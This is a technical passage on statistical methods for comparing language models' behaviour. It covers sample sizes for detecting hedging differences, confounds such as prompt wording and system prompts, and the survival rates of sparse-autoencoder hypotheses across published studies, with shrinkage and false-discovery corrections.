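A result near zero is informative only if the test can detect hedging. To check this, the researcher can instruct model B in a system prompt to point out uncertainty, then run it on the same questions. If the instruction doesn't raise B's score, the prompts or the rubric need revising. Jiang and colleagues included a similar "safety-conscious" instruction in their test of tones.

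### How many prompts the test needs

For independent responses, the usual formula for the number needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models don't differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so four out of five such tests will detect the difference if it exists. With true rates of 30% and 20%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. With rates of 25% and 20%, n is about 1,090.

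Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If A hedges on 30% of prompts, B on 20% and both on 15%, they disagree on 20% of prompts, and about 150 prompts are enough to detect the difference. Errors by the judge increase the number needed. If the judge measures the rates as 31% and 24%, as in the previous section's first example, detecting that smaller gap takes about 630 independent responses per model.

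But 290 responses are only enough to tell a 10-point difference from none, and too few to refute the prediction above. If both models hedge in 20% of responses, the 95% interval will extend about 6.5 points either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero would not rule out a true difference of 5 points. For an 80% chance of ruling it out, the researcher needs about 1,000 responses per model. If the true difference is 10 points, confirming that it is at least 5 takes about 1,160 responses per model.

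It is tempting to reach such numbers by sampling each prompt many times. Let δ be the true difference between the two models' hedging rates on a single prompt. With N prompts and m responses per model to each, the standard error of the average difference is

√[(V + W/m) / N]

V is the variance of δ across prompts. W is the variance from a model answering the same prompt differently each time, summed over the two models. More samples reduce W/m but don't change V. The results below use invented but plausible values of V = 0.04 and W = 0.20.

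| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

A thousand prompts answered once give a more precise result than a hundred prompts answered a hundred times, at a tenth of the cost.

Repeated samples are useful for learning how a model behaves on a particular prompt. If A hedges on the knee question in 5 responses out of 10, its hedging there is partly random, and a single response could mislead us. Repeated samples also help show whether a prompt ever triggers a rare behaviour.

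New prompts are not always independent of one another either. The instructions for the role-play test asked GPT-4o for 50 prompts at a time, and a language model writing that many at once may reuse the same character, such as a lighthouse keeper, in several of them. A researcher can remove near-duplicates, or draw topics from a list and request one prompt for each.

### What else could produce the difference

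A prompt's wording can suggest the answer. A model is more likely to give a warning if asked "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" than if told "Just tell me the dose." If a prompt leads both models to hedge 98% of the time, no difference can appear. If it tells the model to be careful, the model that follows instructions more closely will look more cautious. The person or model writing the prompts should therefore be given the topics but not the hypothesis, and should preferably not be one of the models under test. In the role-play test, GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and was one of the models tested.

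Response length is harder to control. The researcher can ask for answers of about 150 words, but a model that has to be brief may drop its hedges first. Comparing hedges per hundred words understates caution, because explaining doubts makes an answer longer and so lowers the rate. It is safest to run the test both with and without a length limit. If A shows more caution in both, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

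A system prompt can make as much difference as a change of model, as Jiang and colleagues found with their one-line evaluation prompt. A chatbot in an app usually has a long system prompt from its developer, whereas a researcher who uses the same model through an API may use none. If A and B differ in the app but not through the API, the developer's instructions may be the cause. Researchers should therefore state whether their conclusion is about the model or the product.

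Sampling settings need to be comparable too. At a temperature of zero, a model gives almost the same response each time, so repeated samples add almost no information. A limit on output length can cut off the end of an answer, where advice to see a doctor often appears. If A writes longer answers than B, the limit will remove more of this advice from A's answers. For models that reason before answering, the setting for how long they reason may also affect how sure the answer sounds.

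Developers can also update a model without changing its name. The OpenAI model names that Jiang and colleagues list, such as openai/gpt-4o, contain no date, so someone who repeats the test later may reach a different version. A researcher should use dated versions where they exist and record when each response arrived. Sending each prompt to A and B at about the same time prevents an update from coming between A's responses and B's. Repeating a few of the prompts at the end can reveal a change made during the test.

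### Targeted prompts and ordinary use

A critic could object that prompts written to bring out a behaviour can produce a difference that hardly matters in ordinary use. Few people, for example, give a chatbot multi-part coding problems about named characters. Suppose role-play makes up 3% of ordinary prompts, and model A personifies objects in 95% of its role-play responses and model B in 40%. That 55-point difference on role-play prompts would add less than 2 points to the difference across all ordinary prompts.

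The objection is strongest when researchers choose prompts by their results. Suppose models A and B each hedge at random in 20% of responses, whatever the prompt. In a trial run, A will hedge and B will not on about 16% of prompts. A researcher who keeps only these prompts and reuses the trial responses will find a difference of 100 percentage points, but new responses to the same prompts would show no difference on average.

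Some methods search for prompts on which models differ. Dunlap describes one for image generators, CompCon, which repeatedly rewrites a description of a kind of prompt to maximise the share of matching prompts on which two generators diverge. One difference found this way is that the generator PixArt tends to add wet streets to images of desolate cities. This is a good way to discover where models differ, but the rate at which they differ should be measured on prompts written after the description is final.

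Ordinary prompts, by contrast, can miss a behaviour almost entirely. The finetuned Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman hardly showed this in everyday conversations, but did when asked what to wear to a wedding. A developer would want to know about such an assumption even if it affected only one conversation in a thousand.

The best answer to the objection that targeted prompts don't represent ordinary use is to report the rates on both kinds of prompt, along with the share of ordinary prompts that resemble the targeted ones. To test whether model A is more cautious than model B, the researcher would add a fresh random sample of chat prompts to the questions with and without settled answers. Suppose A hedges in 31% of responses to questions without a settled answer and B in 20%, while on ordinary prompts the rates are 14% and 11%. The hypothesis holds for questions without a settled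 answer, but the 3-point difference on ordinary prompts is below the minimum set in advance. "A hedges more on questions without a settled answer" would be a fair summary, but "A is more cautious" would lead a typical user to expect a larger difference than the data support.

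## How often hypotheses survive, and why the reported rates differ

Published survival rates for SAE hypotheses range from under 40% to 90%. The studies start from different pools of hypotheses and count different things as survival, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better hypotheses.

One of the rates comes from *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It started from existing text rather than the models' outputs. For each of about 80 million words, the researchers combined an embedding of the word in context with the probabilities the two models gave it. They trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on these vectors and kept the latents whose top words one model predicted clearly better. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label these latents, and corrected or discarded bad labels.

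A model that predicts tabs well in other people's text may not write many tabs itself, so Tjuatja and Neubig also tested text that the models wrote. They picked eight strings from the labels, four favouring Llama-2-13B and four favouring OLMo-2-13B, and had each model write 500 texts without a prompt. Six of the eight strings were significantly more frequent in the expected model's texts. Only three (tabs, "https" and commas) remain significant if the 5% threshold is divided by eight to allow for the eight tests. The test used new data, but the researchers chose strings that were easy to count, so the result may not hold for their other features.

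### The published rates

| Study | Source of hypotheses | Number tested | Test and threshold | Data | Survived | Baseline without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | SAE, three frontier models | Fewer than 30 | Judge finds a difference above 1 point | Same responses | Over 37% (10 hypotheses) | 37% (LLM-C) |
| Kempf and colleagues | SAE, finetuned Gemma | 40, if the pipeline wrote all it was set to | Judge upholds the direction | Same responses | About 38% (15 hypotheses) | Much higher |
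| Movva, Peng and colleagues | SAE, three sets of human-written texts | 60 | Predicts the target in a joint regression, p < 0.0025 | Held-out texts | 75% | 40% (NLParam) |
| Yan and colleagues | SAE, groups of latents | 29 | Helps judges tell early from late training, p < 0.05 | Same training run, excerpts chosen to show the property | 90% | 21% (LLM summaries) |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | SAE, features about particular strings | 8 | String is more frequent, p < 0.05 | New texts | 75% | None |

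Kempf and colleagues also tested the accepted hypotheses on held-out prompts, but they report average accuracy, not the share that held up. Their paper lists 18 example hypotheses, nine from each method, and all 18 identified the right model more than half the time. The weakest evidence was for an SAE hypothesis about aggressive growth strategies, which was right on 14 of 17 pairs. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. The researchers chose these examples, so the full set may have done worse.

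### Why the largest differences shrink

Any method that picks the largest differences in a sample will pick some that are large partly by luck. Suppose the true differences for a group of latents follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and sampling adds noise with standard deviation σ. If the measured difference is d, the best estimate of the true difference is

d × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

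If τ = 2 points and σ = 1.8 points, the standard error for a property found in 20% of 1,000 responses from each model, the multiplier is 4/7.24, or 0.55. For a measured difference of 6 points, the expected true difference is then about 3.3, and the true value probably lies between 0.7 and 5.9. Some latents with a measured difference of 6 points have a true difference of 6, but more have a true difference of 3 or 4 that sampling error inflated, because small true differences are more common.

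A researcher can estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true differences, by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured differences and taking the square root. If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 2.7 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8, then 2.7² − 1.8² is about 4, which gives τ = 2. With 4,000 responses per model, the noise standard deviation halves to 0.9, and the expected true difference for a measured 6 points is about 5.

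The formula overestimates the shrinkage when a few true differences are much larger than the rest. Grok-4's 46-point lead in offers of further help is probably one of these large differences.

### The same hypotheses under different tests

Suppose a researcher has many hypotheses like the one in this example, each with a measured difference of 6 points, and the judge makes no mistakes. The table gives the share that should pass each test.

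| Test | Expected share that pass |
|---|---|
| Difference above 1 point on the same responses | 100% |
| Difference above 1 point on 1,000 new responses per model | 85% |
| Significant difference (p < 0.05) on those new responses | 46% |
| Difference above 5 points on those new responses | 23% |
| Significant gain in guessing the author, 50 random pairs | Under 5% |
| The same gain, with one response in each pair chosen to show the property | Nearly all |

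The hypotheses are equally good in every row, so it makes no sense to average the five published rates, which would give about 63%. Comparing an SAE with a baseline within one study is more informative, provided the study tests both the same way.

Even within a study, the test may be harder for some methods than for others. Yan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for a gain of 34 points for one group of latents, but a p-value of 0.071 for a gain of 35 points for a single latent. With 50 pairs and three judges, the second p-value should also have been below 0.0001. The single latent almost certainly had fewer pairs, and the published figures suggest that the hypotheses from LLM summaries did too. Some of those hypotheses may have failed because they had too few excerpts, in which case the gap between 90% and 21% is too wide.

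The pools of hypotheses also differ, because Yan and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both filtered their latents more strictly than Jiang and colleagues did. A stricter filter before the test usually raises the survival rate, but it may also remove true hypotheses, which then go uncounted.

### From 65,536 latents to a tested sentence

The comparisons of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models show how many candidates remain after each step.

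| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Latents in the SAE | 65,536 |
| Latents with a label from Goodfire | 61,521 |
| Latents selected and relabelled | Up to 200 per comparison |
| Hypotheses written | At most 10 per comparison |
| Hypotheses the judge upheld | 10 across all three comparisons |
| Of these, differences too large for chance after a strict correction | 8 |
| Hypotheses tested on new prompts | 0 |

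Most of this reduction is harmless, because most latents have nothing to do with how the models differ, and merging five latents for closing offers into one sentence loses little. But a true difference can be lost at any step. A latent might rank 201st and just miss the cutoff, or the language model might leave out a difference that seems dull. The verification rate doesn't measure these losses, since it covers only the sentences that were written.

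No study in the table put one set of hypotheses through every kind of test. Kempf and colleagues came closest. They checked their hypotheses on the original responses and then on held-out prompts from the same source, but didn't write new prompts for each hypothesis or have people grade a sample. Jiang and colleagues did write new prompts for two hypotheses, and both held up, but those hypotheses came from searches for correlations, not from output diffing. Yan and colleagues used experts, language-model judges and volunteers, but on overlapping sets of hypotheses, and only 18 reached the volunteers.

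The reported rate also depends on which step it measures. If 38% of hypotheses pass the first check and 90% of those hold up on new prompts, then 34% of the original hypotheses survive both steps, and a paper could truthfully report any of the three figures.

### Correcting for thousands of comparisons

Shrinkage adjusts the size of a difference, but a researcher also needs to know how many of the selected differences are false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which 100 truly differ between two groups of texts. If testing each concept at the 5% level finds all 100, it also finds about 495 others by chance, so about 83% of the 595 discoveries would be false.

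The Bonferroni correction makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it also misses many real differences. Carlson instead limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k in advance. The method treats each latent as a yes-or-no measurement of a text, as output diffing does, and could be used to compare two models that answered the same prompts.

For each prompt and latent, the researcher records 1 if only A's response activates the latent, −1 if only B's does, and 0 otherwise. The average over prompts is the frequency difference. Dividing it by its standard error puts common and rare latents on the same scale.

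The researcher then simulates what noise alone would produce. For each prompt, they draw a random number from a normal distribution and multiply that prompt's deviations from the averages by it, using the same number for all latents. Summing the results across prompts gives one simulated difference per latent. These differences are only noise, but they remain correlated for latents that tend to be active together, such as those for "may" and "might". The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this correlation, so it is stricter than necessary.

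The computer repeats this many times and records the k-th largest simulated difference each time. The threshold is the value that this k-th largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. If at least k latents pass, further rounds can lower the threshold for the rest.

Suppose k is 10 and 200 latents pass. With 95% confidence, at most 9 of them (4.5%) are false. If the researcher can accept 10% false discoveries, the method lets them add the 12 latents with the next-largest differences. Even if all 12 were false, at most 21 of the 212 would be false, which is just under 10%.

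The mathematics holds only for small k. Carlson suggests using a placebo test to find how large k can be. In output diffing, this could mean deciding at random, for each prompt, whether to swap A's and B's responses. Any latent that still passes is a false discovery, so if many more than k latents pass, k is too large.

This guarantee applies to latents, but not to a sentence that a language model writes by merging several of them. Carlson avoids merging by having a language model describe each discovered latent separately, using the researcher's own texts. A classifier then tests each description on held-out texts. The main score is the share of texts on which the description and the latent agree. Like a judge's overall accuracy, this score can be misleadingly high when a latent is rare. In that case, precision and recall, which Carlson also defines, are more useful.

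### Would a second SAE give the same hypotheses?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs trained on less data learn the same latents as a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They matched each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE to maximise total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and the decoder, which determines its direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

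The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAE uses a sparsity penalty, while BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Both matchings agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
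| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

A match between latents in two SAEs is only weak evidence that they respond to the same thing. In one matched pair with medium similarity, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference SAE, so good reconstruction is no evidence that another SAE would contain the same latents.

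These SAEs differ in how much data they were trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose varied the random starting point instead. According to Ghosh and colleagues, they found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points learn substantially different latents. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change between starting points contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. If that is true of the SAEs used for output diffing, the most useful latents may be the more stable ones.

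Different latents can also lead to the same hypothesis. One SAE might have a single latent for hedging and another might have separate ones for "might", "perhaps" and medical doubts, but a language model could summarise either as "hedges more". Tjuatja and Neubig's results offer some support for this. Their method needs a new SAE for every pair of models because the SAE's input includes the models' probabilities. When they compared Llama with OLMo at two sizes, Llama was better both times at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at commas, semicolons and other kinds of whitespace. Both comparisons used the same texts, and the researchers grouped the labels partly by hand, so the results show agreement only on broad themes.

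The direct test for output diffing would be to run the whole pipeline with two SAEs and have one judge grade both sets of hypotheses on the same held-out prompts. Overlap between the hypotheses would be more informative than overlap between the latents.

Even with a stable SAE, a hypothesis that holds for one training run may also fail for another. Yan and colleagues had two training runs of their Diplomacy agent, which improved in only one. In that run, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game became more active from about the sixth batch, while in the other run it stayed flat. The hypothesis that the agent gets better at ending phases during training therefore holds only for the run that improved.

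### Would an LLM baseline?

Language models can give different answers when the same texts arrive in a different order. Jiang and colleagues planted patterns in a collection of texts, such as the Croatian texts with emojis, then gave a language model the whole collection and asked for up to ten correlations between different properties. They shuffled the texts ten times, and even at a temperature of zero the model found the planted patterns in some orders and missed them in others. Their own method recovered the patterns when it used the larger Llama SAE, and its counts don't depend on the order of the texts.

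This test was about correlations within one dataset, and it probably overstates the problem for output diffing. In output diffing, the LLM baselines read the responses to one prompt at a time, so the order of the prompts should matter less. Their results can still vary from run to run, as VibeCheck's axes did. The SAE pipeline isn't fully stable either, because a language model labels the latents and decides which ones to merge. Running each pipeline on several random halves of the prompts would show how often it produces the same hypotheses.

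### What each surviving hypothesis costs

The table uses published token counts to give a rough estimate of cost for the three frontier-model comparisons. Each figure is the total number of tokens, in millions, divided by the number of valid hypotheses.

| Tokens counted | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses only | 0.35 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Generating, and grading ten hypotheses at a time | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
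| Generating, and grading one hypothesis at a time | 6.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 |

The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the judge reads all 2.4 million tokens of responses on each pass, and that each baseline proposed 30 hypotheses and the SAE 27, the largest number consistent with its verification rate. They leave out the judge's instructions and written reasoning, and give equal weight to tokens read by Llama and Gemini.

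The SAE's cost advantage over the baselines falls from seven or eight times to about three times when the judge grades ten hypotheses together, as it did in Kempf and colleagues' study. It falls to between 1.3 and 1.6 times when the judge grades them one by one. Grading in groups is cheaper, but the judge's verdict on one hypothesis might affect its verdict on the next, which a researcher could check by grading a sample both ways. Testing on held-out prompts would narrow the gap further, because every method would then also need new responses from all ten models.
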